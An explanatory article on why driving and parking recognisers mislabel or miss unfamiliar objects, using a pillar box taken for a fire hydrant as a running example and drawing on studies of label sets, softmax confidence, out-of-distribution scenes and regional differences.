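# Object-recognition failures on unfamiliar scenes in automated driving and parking

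## How a car recognises objects, and the mailbox taken for a hydrant

A car that drives or parks itself has to keep track of where the other vehicles are, where the kerb runs, and whether the shape ahead is a cyclist or a litter bin. Much of this information comes from the recogniser, a neural network trained to find objects in the sensor data and label each one from a fixed list. Engineers choose this list, called the label set, before training starts, and any street has more kinds of object than it covers. When the car meets an object that isn't on the list, or one that looks unlike the training examples, the recogniser may miss it or label it as something else. A wrong label can affect the car's prediction of where the object will go, the path the car takes and where it stops.

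In a hypothetical example, a car is looking for a place to stop on a British street. Its recogniser detects a pillar box, a red iron postbox about as tall as an adult, beside the kerb and labels it "fire hydrant". As a result, the car would probably pass up a legal parking space. The same system also recognises pedestrians, but this example was chosen because the process is easier to follow when the consequences are mild.

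### Who is driving, and where

How much a wrong label matters depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, without needing a human to watch. The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and automated driving systems start at Level 3, where a person must still take over on request. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities, works at Level 4, whereas Tesla has sold its "Full Self-Driving" to car owners as a Level 2 system. Automatic parking also usually counts as Level 2.

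The "set limits" are called the operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds and conditions in which a system is designed to work. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the one for an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber restricted the car to non-highway routes it had already mapped, at no more than 45 mph. The car could drive by day or night and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced only the map limit, and the human operator was responsible for keeping to the others. The definition of an operational design domain doesn't cover types of object. Pillar boxes are common in British towns, so a car can be well inside its domain and still have no category for one.

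When a defect is found in vehicles already on the road, the formal correction is a safety recall, which for software often means sending the car an update. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and oversees recalls.

### A label set with no mailbox in it

Developers publish little about the label sets in their cars, so this section uses a public one instead. COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for a decade to train and compare recognisers. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) explained in *Microsoft COCO* how they chose its object types. They merged the types of an older dataset with frequent words for visible things, then asked children aged four to eight to name every object they could see indoors and outdoors. That produced 272 candidates. The researchers scored each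 from 1 to 5 for how common, useful and distinct it was, balanced the selection across groups such as animals and furniture, and dropped types for which they could not easily gather more than 5,000 examples. This left 91 types, of which the 2014 release covered 80.

"Fire hydrant" is one of the 80 names. *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) lists it in an outdoor group whose other members are traffic light, stop sign, parking meter and bench. No mailbox, postbox or letter box appears in that group or elsewhere in the full list published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mailbox is also missing from the 272 candidates, which include "aardvark", "fax machine" and "jetpack".

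Because COCO has no mailbox type, a recogniser trained only on its types cannot give an object that label. Ultralytics, which maintains a widely used family of recognisers called YOLO, supplies a settings file for training on COCO's 118,287 training images. The file numbers every object type, starting from 0 for "person"; "fire hydrant" is number 10. For each region of the image that might hold an object, a recogniser of this kind computes the corners of a box and one score per type, s₀ to s₇₉, with no score for mailboxes. The label is the type with the largest score. That score becomes the confidence score, in some designs after being multiplied by a separate estimate that the box holds any object at all. If the pillar box scores 0.81 as a hydrant and 0.06 as a parking meter (invented figures), the recogniser outputs "fire hydrant, 0.81".

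The recogniser may also fail to report the pillar box at all. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, 2020) describes the aim of an object detector as finding everything it is trained to identify while ignoring all other regions, including random objects. By that standard, ignoring the pillar box is correct. A recogniser trained on COCO can therefore either ignore the box or misname it, and a high confidence score does not make the name right.

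Misnaming of this kind is common enough to lower recognisers' test scores. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added 3,772 photographs of 50 types of object outside COCO's list to COCO's usual 5,000 test images. The researchers checked by hand that the added photographs contained no COCO objects, so any box a recogniser drew on them was a false alarm. They measured performance with AP50, a score out of 100 that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, and that falls when false alarms have higher confidence than correct boxes. One strong recogniser, YOLOv9-E, dropped from 72.8 to 65.7, and every recogniser trained on the fixed list lost between 2.8 and 7.8 points. Most of the drop came from false alarms with substantial confidence. On a stricter version of the measure, YOLOv9-E fell from 55.6 to 50.2, but recovered to 54.5 when the researchers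 disregarded boxes on the added photographs with confidence above 0.3.

Liu and colleagues picked photographs that another recogniser had already got wrong, so the set is deliberately hard and the figures do not measure how often a recogniser names an unlisted object. The results do establish that the errors carry over from one design to another and that they can follow resemblance, as when koalas, sea lions and dugongs tended to be labelled as bears. Labelling a red column at the kerb as a hydrant would be the same sort of error. The high scores common in such cases have to do with training, which rewards choosing well among the listed types and gives little practice at declining to choose.

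Adding "mailbox" to the list of labels should fix the error for mailboxes, given enough labelled examples. Adding only the word is less reliable. Liu and colleagues also tested recognisers that take their labels as typed text, and supplied the names of all 50 extra types. YOLO-World-X's score on the mixed test rose slightly, from 57.4 to 58.1. Grounding DINO-B's score fell from 71.0 to 66.9, though the researchers caution that this model can behave anomalously when given the extra names.

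Using fewer labels is another way to avoid this kind of mistake. The NTSB found that Uber's test car had only four: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which meant an unknown object. A pillar box would belong under "other", which is correct but vague. A hydrant, a traffic cone and a cardboard box would also be "other", though a car that must obey parking rules has reason to tell them apart. Label sets for driving therefore trade detail against the number of ways to be wrong, and COCO, built for general photographs, shows only the detailed side of that trade-off.

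### From the sensors to the steering

Uber's test car and Waymo's taxis both carry cameras, lidar and radar as their main sensors. On a car like these, a camera would record the pillar box as a patch of red pixels. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse that returns after about 67 nanoseconds has hit something 10 metres away. A few hundred such points would trace the front of the column. Radar does much the same with radio waves and is good at measuring speed, which for the pillar box is zero relative to the ground. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes roughly these roles, with lidar used for three-dimensional shape, cameras for meaning (the text on a sign, the colour of a traffic light) and radar for velocity and for rain, fog or dust. Many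 cars add ultrasonic sensors for parking. Uber's car had twelve, with a range of 5 metres, but they were not in use at the time of the crash.

In the next step, detection, the recogniser proposes many overlapping boxes, and two filters reduce their number, as Ultralytics explains in its teaching material. The first drops every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold, 0.25 by default. On a sample photograph of a bus, a threshold of 0.10 leaves seven boxes, 0.25 leaves five and 0.75 leaves four. The second removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and discarding others of the same type that overlap it too much. A pillar box could therefore, in principle, keep two boxes, one labelled as a hydrant and the other as a parking meter. Ultralytics advises lowering the threshold where a miss would be serious, although this produces more false alarms. Changing the threshold would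 not correct the pillar box's label, because its score of 0.81 is above any threshold that an engineer would be likely to pick.

Tracking then links what the car detects from one moment to the next, so that fifty detections of a red column become a single object with a position and a speed. The label starts to matter in motion prediction, which estimates where that object will be in the next few seconds. Uber's software assigned goals to objects according to their labels. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Mistaking the pillar box for a hydrant does no harm at this stage, because neither object moves.

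The planner chooses the car's path and speed using the output of the earlier stages, the map and the traffic rules. If its rules include keeping clear of hydrants, it rejects the space beside the mailbox mistaken for a hydrant and looks for another. The last stage turns the chosen path into commands for steering, brakes and motor. The recogniser's mistake therefore changes how the car moves, even though every later stage works as designed.

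### Something solid, and what it is

The car has to determine whether something solid is there and what it is. In the example, it mistakes the pillar box for something else but does not hit anything, because it correctly detects a solid object. It can do this largely without labels, since lidar points a metre and a half above the pavement indicate an obstacle of some kind. Identifying the object depends on the label set and the training data, and relies heavily on the cameras.

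In practice, identifying an object and detecting that something solid is there are not fully separate. Uber's software treated an object classed as "other" as a possible obstacle only if it stood directly in the car's path, so the classification helped decide whether a solid object counted. A car with only cameras has to do both tasks from the same pixels. The two errors also call for different defences. Waymo runs a separate layer of software that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. A check like that should catch a path that runs into the pillar box, but it is much less useful against a needlessly rejected parking space, because driving past a free space breaks no physical limit or traffic law.

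### Systems trained end to end

For about two decades, developers built automated driving systems as separate modules with hand-designed connections between them. An end-to-end system replaces some or all of those connections with learned ones. In its purest form, a single network turns sensor data into a driving path. Engineers train it on recorded driving and don't require it to produce a list of objects as an intermediate step.

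By 2025 and 2026 the main developers had all moved in this direction, some further than others. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as building networks that go straight from raw sensor data to steering commands. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasted his company's network with the modular, sensor-heavy systems of most competitors. He said Tesla gave up modules, though they were easier to debug, because "codifying human values was really difficult".

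Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system with three components. The first quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data and produces explicit objects along with learned numerical descriptions of the scene. The second is a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. It draws on general knowledge for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third takes in both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Engineers train the whole system end to end, meaning that they use errors in the final path to adjust all the earlier parts. A conference slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same layout, with "objects" still marked as an output.

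The two camps' systems may be more alike than their publicity suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov sees "end-to-end" as a way of training that modular systems can also use. It also points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a separate "safety expert sub-system". Waymo's vice president for onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. He gave no comparative figures, and Axios notes that the standard he proposes favours the company with the longest record.

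When a car mistakes a pillar box for a fire hydrant, systems that keep explicit objects differ from pure end-to-end networks mostly in what an engineer can inspect afterwards. A system with explicit objects can log "fire hydrant, 0.81", which an engineer can find and use to correct the training data. An end-to-end network may never label the object, but it can still skip the parking space because the red pillar box resembles hydrants that human drivers avoided in its training recordings. A single network can also output a list of objects alongside its path, as Waymo's research model EMMA does, but a correct list would not prove that the path depended on it.

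## Out-of-distribution scenes and why recognisers mislabel them

Recognisers mislabel the pillar box because COCO has no label for it, but they make similar errors on some objects that do have one. COCO includes "truck", yet few training photographs show the underside and row of wheels that a camera sees when a truck lies on its side. Researchers call both scenes out of distribution, meaning unlike the recogniser's training data. A more exact definition explains why the two scenes need different corrections.

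### Training images and street images

Let x be an image, or the part of an image inside a box, and let y be its correct label. The training data come from a probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each kind of image occurs with each label. The images the car encounters on the road come from a distribution Q(x, y). Standard training assumes that P and Q are the same. A scene is out of distribution when it can occur under Q but has little or no probability under P.

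*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which the distributions can differ. In a semantic shift, the correct labels on the road never occur in training, so P(y) = 0 for each of them. The paper's strict definition requires that the two sets of labels have nothing in common. A street is a milder case, since cars and pedestrians are in both sets and only some objects, such as pillar boxes, are missing from the training set. In a covariate shift, the labels and their relation to the images stay the same, P(y|x) = Q(y|x), but the images change, so P(x) ≠ Q(x). Fog, for example, gives a truck paler colours and softer edges in the camera image but doesn't change its label.

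P(y) = 0 means that no object in the training data is labelled y, though such objects may still appear in the images. COCO's street photographs probably include some mailboxes, but nobody labelled them, so they counted as background during training.

A rare case can arise even when P and Q are identical, because an object from the car's normal surroundings may appear so seldom that a finite training set does not contain it. Suppose that one street image in a million shows an overturned truck (an invented rate). A random sample of 118,287 images, the size of COCO's training set, would then have a probability of (1 − 0.000001)^118,287, or about 89%, of containing none. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at Bosch, stress in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that developers only ever have a sample of the conditions in which the car will drive, and that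 the sample can miss parts of them. Rare events can matter as much for safety as frequent ones if the harm is severe, but standard training weights every image equally.

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch distinguish the distribution of things on the road from the distribution of sensor readings. As a camera ages, the pixels it records change even if the street stays the same. The arrival of electric scooters, by contrast, changed what was on the street. Many datasets contain no scooter riders, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a recogniser trained on such data to label these riders as pedestrians.

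People can also fool a recogniser on purpose, for instance with a printed patch on a stop sign, but this section covers only scenes that arise without anyone intending to fool it.

### An overturned truck, a deer and a pillar box

The pillar box is a new object type for a recogniser trained on COCO, but it isn't rare, since a car in a British town may pass several in a day. If engineers added the label "mailbox" and trained the recogniser on American photographs, the pillar box would become a known type in an unfamiliar form. Differences between countries often cause errors of this second kind.

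A deer on a country road is also a new type for this recogniser, since COCO's ten animal classes include the bear, the zebra and the giraffe but not the deer, and on most roads it is a rare case too. With a broader label such as "animal", the deer would belong to a known type, and correct recognition would depend on whether the training images showed enough deer, including some at night or half hidden by a hedge.

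The overturned truck belongs to a listed type and is unusual only in its form. It also involves a covariate shift if trucks overturn more or less often where the car drives than where the training cameras recorded, or if the people who assembled the training data left out accident scenes. Otherwise P(x) and Q(x) agree, and the training sample is just too small.

Whether a scene is out of distribution depends on the particular recogniser's label set and training data, so it cannot be judged from the photograph alone. Correcting the pillar box error requires a new label as well as training examples, while correcting the truck error requires only examples.

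### Whether "corner case" is a usable category

Engineers often call troublesome scenes "corner cases". *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a collection of such scenes for testing recognisers, sets two conditions for a corner case. The object must block, or be about to block, a path the car could take, and it must be novel, either because it belongs to no common type or because it is an unusual example of one. The common types are those of SODA10M, a driving dataset that labels pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles.

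A deer standing in the lane and the overturned truck meet both conditions, but the pillar box does not, because Li and colleagues exclude static objects off the road. Their definition suits the study of collisions, but it leaves out an object that makes a car reject a legal parking space. It also depends heavily on the reference list. Traffic cones, barriers and similar objects make up most of CODA's corner cases. They are common at roadworks, but they count as novel because SODA10M has no label for them.

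Lin, Bai and colleagues object to building tests from rare or unseen categories. They argue that rarity doesn't guarantee a real shift in distribution, that such collections often have little to do with real use, and that the approach doesn't work for models trained on huge quantities of loosely labelled images, because nobody can list the categories those images cover. They prefer to ask whether training covered an object's meaning well enough. Under their definition, a common object can be out of distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in a distorted form.

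Defining these scenes by what training covered is also difficult, because researchers have to infer that coverage from how models behave. Lin, Bai and colleagues describe recent work that even counts images as out of distribution when a model misclassifies them, but that definition can't explain why the model misclassified them. "Corner case" is still a useful name for a test set whose makers state their conditions and reference list, as Li and colleagues did. It is less useful for counting how many problem scenes engineers have left to fix. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody can describe an open road in unlimited detail, so no complete list of such scenes exists.

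### How "hydrant" gets 97%

The arithmetic behind a confident wrong label is short. Suppose a recogniser has only four labels and computes these raw scores for the pillar box: 6 for hydrant, 2 for pole, 1 for sign and 0 for pedestrian. Many networks convert raw scores into confidence scores with the softmax function. For label i, with raw score sᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)],

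where k is the number of labels. Here exp(6) is 403.4, and the other three terms are 7.4, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 414.5, so "hydrant" gets 403.4 / 414.5, or 97.3%. "Pole" gets 1.8%, "sign" 0.7% and "pedestrian" 0.2%.

None of the four labels is right, but the shares must add up to 100%, with none set aside for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the gaps between raw scores. Subtracting 5 from every score gives 1, −3, −4 and −5, and "hydrant" still gets 97.3%. A high share therefore means only that "hydrant" scored well above the other labels, and the match may still be poor.

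Some recognisers avoid this constraint by scoring each type separately or by adding "background" to the list. Every listed object can then score low at once, but whether they all do for a pillar box depends on training.

Training usually adjusts a softmax network's internal numbers to reduce the average cross-entropy, which for each example is −ln(p), where p is the confidence given to the correct label. A hydrant photograph labelled "hydrant" with 97.3% confidence has a cross-entropy of 0.027, while 25% confidence would give 1.39. Every training example has a correct label on the list, so four equal scores are never the best response, and training favours any feature that separates the listed types from each other. If a squat red body is enough to tell hydrants from grey poles and flat signs, the network can rely on it and may then mistake a pillar box, which also has a red body, for a hydrant.

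Cross-entropy with softmax is a sound way to estimate the probability of each label for images drawn from P. The 97.3% is such an estimate, and it has no clear meaning for an object that never appears with its own label in P. Confidence scores are often too high even on familiar images.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large class of networks, confidence rises as images become stranger. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear steps divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

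Their proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the raw score of type i is α(vᵢ·x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ and aᵢ are fixed. The difference between the score of the type with the largest vᵢ·x and every other score therefore grows linearly with α. Softmax depends on these differences, so the confidence approaches 100%. Doubling the raw scores in the hydrant example, to 12, 4, 2 and 0, raises the confidence from 97.3% to 99.96%. The result holds for almost every x, provided no two types have identical coefficients in a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

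The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and α therefore cannot grow forever. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much of the effect remains. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten types of animal and vehicle, then multiplied random noise by α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 8.1. When they brought the scaled noise back within the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

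The tests with ordinary photographs are closer to the problem on the road. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on test images of its own ten types of object, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which contains a hundred other types of object. Confidence was lower on the two unfamiliar sets, but not by enough to reveal that none of the network's labels was correct.

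Hein and colleagues then retrained the network to give low confidence on noise and on altered versions of the noise. Average confidence on house numbers dropped from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76.4%. The pillar box is more like the CIFAR-100 images, because it is an ordinary object that shares colours and shapes with the listed types. The theorem shows that confidence cannot be a general measure of unfamiliarity. It explains less about the hydrant error, which happens because the pillar box resembles a hydrant, not because it is far from the training data.

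Only some network designs are overconfident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved that an older type of network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, gives nearly equal confidence to all labels when the input is far enough from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network and adds an extra class whose score exceeds those of the original classes far from the training data. The proof rules out arbitrarily high confidence only at great distances, so it gives no guarantee for a pillar box that closely resembles a hydrant.

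### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

A recogniser can mislabel an object because of the camera angle, even when the correct label is one it can assign. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this with detailed computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. They rendered each object against a plain background and gave the images to Inception-v3, a network that assigns one of 1,000 labels to a whole picture. They first used ordinary views to check that the computer graphics weren't causing errors. The network labelled 83% of these correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs.

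The researchers then rotated and moved the objects at random. For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the correct label in only 3.09% of poses. Rotating an object about 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled view could be enough to cause an error. Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that the network labels a slightly rotated fire truck a "school bus" with near-certain confidence. Changing the lighting made little difference. YOLOv3, a recogniser trained on COCO that draws boxes around objects as a car's recogniser does, also mislabelled 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

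The 3.09% figure comes from random poses, which include buses hanging upside down in mid-air and trucks so far away that they fill only a few pixels. A car will seldom or never meet most of these poses, so the figure is not an error rate for driving. Recognition was reliable only within a narrow range of poses, which matters more for a car because trucks tip over and cars end up sideways across a lane.

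Unfamiliar scenes can produce confident errors, but the typical error in this experiment had low confidence. Across objects, the median confidence was 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for correct ones. Errors with a confidence of 0.7 or above occurred throughout the range of poses and involved 797 different wrong labels. In a recogniser that discards boxes below 0.25, low-confidence errors would tend to become misses, while confident errors would reach the planner as objects of the wrong type.

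Alcorn and colleagues added difficult poses of their objects to the training data, but this gave limited help, as the network still did poorly on other objects of the same types.

Later networks shared much of the weakness. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that people did very well, while six types of image network and most of the vision-language models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, were brittle. Gemini 1.5 was highly robust. When the researchers limited viewing time, human performance fell to the level of the networks. They attribute this to the additional mental steps, and therefore time, that people need to make sense of an odd pose. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but the Gemini result already showed that the weakness was not inevitable.

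### Wrong labels, misses and flicker

A recogniser may give an unfamiliar object the wrong label, miss it by treating it as background, or change its label from one camera frame to the next. The hydrant example involves a wrong label, but misses may be more common.

Part of the reason is that a recogniser learns from whole scenes. Regions with labelled objects serve as examples of the listed types, and everything else serves as an example of background. Li and colleagues note that unknown objects usually fall into the background during training. If the training scenes contain unlabelled mailboxes, for example, the network is in effect trained to ignore them.

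For *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) labelled 1,853 objects outside COCO's 80 types in 890 photographs. They compared a standard recogniser's confidence scores for these unknown objects, for known objects and for background. They measured the difference between two groups as the average amount one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. Known objects and background were 0.530 apart, but unknown objects and background were only 0.126 apart. Judged by confidence alone, most unknown objects looked like background.

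Wrong labels were still far from rare. Zhang and colleagues built a system that keeps the standard recogniser's label when its confidence passes a threshold of 0.25. It gave unknown objects the label of a known class 308 times, or about one unknown object in six if none was counted twice. A plain recogniser with the same threshold but no way to flag unknown objects would presumably have missed most of the others. The test images were general photographs, so the proportions may differ on the road.

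Flicker occurs when two labels have nearly equal scores. If the raw scores for the pillar box are 2.1 for hydrant, 2.0 for pole, 1 for sign and 0 for pedestrian, softmax gives hydrant 42% and pole 38%. A slight change in the view could swap the top two scores and change the label to "pole". A moving car's view changes in every frame, and very small rotations could change a label in the pose experiments, so some flicker is to be expected. A box can also appear and vanish as its confidence crosses the threshold. Abrecht and colleagues mention that combining several sensors can make predictions more stable over time. Tracking software has to determine whether a flickering object is one thing or several, which can turn a small error into a larger one.

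### Unusual objects in real road scenes

CODA provided an early measurement on real roads. Li and colleagues drew on three driving datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China, the largest of which has a million scenes. To find candidates in the largest, they wrote software that grouped lidar points into solid objects, then removed those that a second network identified as buildings, vegetation or other scenery and those that an existing recogniser already labelled as common road users. This ruled out about 90% of the scenes. People checked the rest and kept 1,057, roughly one in every thousand scenes in the dataset. With selections from the two smaller datasets, CODA has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects of 34 types. More than 90% of the objects are of types other than common road users.

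The main measure was mean average recall. Recall is the share of real objects that a recogniser finds, and it is averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how much the recogniser's box must overlap the true one, from 50% to 95%. The best recogniser in 2022, a RetinaNet model trained on the driving dataset BDD100K, scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on BDD100K's own test images.

Several things contribute to the 12.8%. When boxes only had to meet the 50% overlap requirement, the same recogniser found 23.2% of the objects, so a good part of the shortfall came from badly placed boxes. It also scored only 27.5% on CODA's unusual examples of common types, and the change of country may have contributed. Li and colleagues attributed the better results of recognisers trained on BDD100K to that dataset's larger label set.

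CODA's best-known figure measures how often recognisers miss objects, and is little guide to how often they mislabel unusual ones. Li and colleagues counted an object as found if any box fitted it, whatever its label, because they considered detecting an obstacle more important than identifying it. A recogniser would score no lower for labelling every traffic cone "pedestrian".

CODA-LM, the successor to CODA, uses written annotations instead of boxes. It has about 10,000 images with descriptions of the whole scene, analyses of the unusual objects and driving suggestions. A language model drafted material and people inspected it. *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025) describes a competition in which vision-language models had to produce such texts. Developers have since begun to train on the same material. *AppleVLM* (2026), a driving system based on a vision-language model, used CODA-LM's 9,768 scenes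 to fine-tune its model, that is, to train it further on specialised examples. This may well improve the model's driving, but those scenes can no longer test how it handles unfamiliar ones.

### Recognisers that accept typed names

Developers train open-vocabulary recognisers on large collections of images with descriptions, so the recognisers can connect words with appearances that no fixed label set covers. Zhang and colleagues showed a few CODA images with boxes drawn by several recent systems, but gave no scores. Figures are available for LostAndFound, a similar collection of street scenes in which researchers placed small objects such as toys on the road.

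Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used 179 of these photographs in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* They typed five general descriptions into each recogniser that accepts text, and measured average recall in the same way as for CODA. Faster R-CNN, a conventional recogniser that takes no text, reached 16.6%. The results for two open-vocabulary recognisers depended strongly on how the descriptions were worded.

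| Text typed in | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|
| object | 73.5% | 11.7% |
| object, animal, person | 82.0% | 42.4% |
| object on the street | 56.5% | 65.3% |
| obstacle on the street | 40.3% | 4.9% |
| something on the street | 26.3% | 21.0% |

The best of these results are much better than Faster R-CNN's. The comparison with CODA's 12.8% is only rough, because the photographs differ and Mütze and colleagues left out objects smaller than 3,000 pixels. The dependence on wording is a practical problem. A person would regard "object on the street" and "obstacle on the street" as much the same request, but the change cut YOLO-World's recall from 65.3% to 4.9%.

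When prompted with the word "object" at a low confidence threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO found 154 of the 179 labelled objects but also drew 1,888 boxes that counted as false alarms. Many of these boxes may have been correct, because a parked car is also an object and the dataset labels only the items placed on the road. A planner would still have to filter out the irrelevant boxes.

Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to add strange objects to the same scenes. Grounding DINO missed 16% of them, compared with 14% of the real objects. An object's position affected the result more than its type did, and in some scenes the recogniser missed almost everything. Unfamiliar arrangements may be harder for these recognisers than unfamiliar objects.

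Wide training also helps with familiar types of object in bad weather, though unevenly. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports results on foggy street scenes using mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Grounding DINO scored 34.3 without special training. A conventional recogniser, trained on clear-weather scenes and built on a different underlying image network, scored 29.6. Grounding DINO was much better on trucks (32.8 against 15.1) but much worse on riders (16.7 against 39.3).

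Detecting an object is easier than identifying its type, and a recogniser has to identify the pillar box. Two studies of street fixtures in Chinese cities tested whether open-vocabulary recognisers could find particular types from a typed name, and both found that they did much better after fine-tuning on labelled examples. In *SVII-3D* (2026), Grounding DINO's average precision as supplied was 25.4% in Wuhan and 26.5% in Shanghai. Fine-tuning on local examples raised it to 73.1% and 77.5%. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) reports a similar gain for a related model, from 28.9% to 83.1%.

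Recognition is harder when an object has no ordinary name. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), testers had up to five attempts to describe each object so that at least one of two open-vocabulary recognisers would find it. Common objects such as mugs and drills took almost no effort, but the success rate for six objects built from Meccano kits was 57.0%. The tests did not use road scenes, but fallen cargo and wreckage can be just as hard to describe in advance.

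*Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that open-vocabulary recognisers for lidar data still choose from a list provided by the user, and that the standard tests measure how well the output fits this list. Adding "mailbox" to the list takes much less work than relabelling a dataset, but if nobody thinks to add it, the recogniser must again choose a label for a pillar box from a list that includes hydrants and parking meters but not mailboxes.

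### Vision-language models and unusual scenes

Vision-language models, like the one in Waymo's system, can describe a scene without relying on a list of object names. Tests in 2026 gave mixed evidence about how well this works. Lin, Bai and colleagues put about 40,000 yes-or-no questions to ten leading models, asking about objects that were out of place, inconspicuous or oddly shaped. Performance dropped noticeably, even though the object types were common. The researchers had used other image-and-text models to select images of objects that those models matched poorly with their names. Some drop was therefore likely, and its size does not indicate how often such failures occur on the road.

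*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found a related weakness with objects that don't usually appear in the surrounding scene. The models had systematic trouble classifying them, and most scored only about 30% on questions about an object's colour. A deer in a motorway tunnel would be an example. Relying on the surroundings to identify objects helps a model in ordinary scenes but makes errors more likely in strange ones.

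A model can also omit an object it can recognise. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models written radiology cases that contained a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Shin repeated the test with 36 written driving scenarios and found a weaker form of the same effect, apparently because the road hazards were more conspicuous. Because the scenarios were text rather than camera images, they are only indirect evidence about cars, but they suggest that a model asked only about the vehicle ahead might leave out a deer at the roadside that it would report if asked to describe the whole scene.

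## Objects that look different from one region to another

In the United States, a fire hydrant is a squat iron column at the kerb. Most British hydrants are underground beneath a metal cover, and a small yellow plate with a black H on a nearby wall or post marks their location. A recogniser that learned "fire hydrant" only from American photographs would miss nearly every hydrant on a British street, because the cover and plate look nothing like the column. It might also mistake pillar boxes for hydrants.

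### Look, frequency and rule

An object can differ between regions in its appearance, its frequency or the rule that applies to it. Appearance is the distribution of images x for a given label y, P(x|y). British mailboxes are mostly red columns, while American streets have blue boxes on short legs and small private boxes on posts. Roadworks signs are orange diamonds in the United States and red-bordered triangles in Britain.

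The frequency of each object class, P(y), differs between regions. Auto-rickshaws are common on Indian streets but rare in Germany, so a German training set might contain none, and a developer there would have little reason to add a label for them.

A car could recognise every hydrant correctly and still park illegally, or pass up legal spaces, if it applied another region's parking rules. New York forbids parking within 15 feet of a hydrant, and Britain has no general rule of that kind.

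Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, a shape that means "give way" in Britain and the United States. The probability of a label given the image, P(y|x), therefore changes from one country to another, and a network cannot label the shape correctly in all three countries unless it also uses the sign's text or the country as input.

Training data come from few places. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, found that the datasets cover an average of 1.8 countries each, and that rural roads are even scarcer than foreign cities.

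### Household objects in 54 countries

The best-known measurement of regional differences used photographs of household objects, not street scenes. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems on photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial cloud services, and the sixth was a network trained on public data. The photographs covered 117 types of object and came with each household's monthly income. Each system gave its top five labels for each photograph, and people judged whether any was correct.

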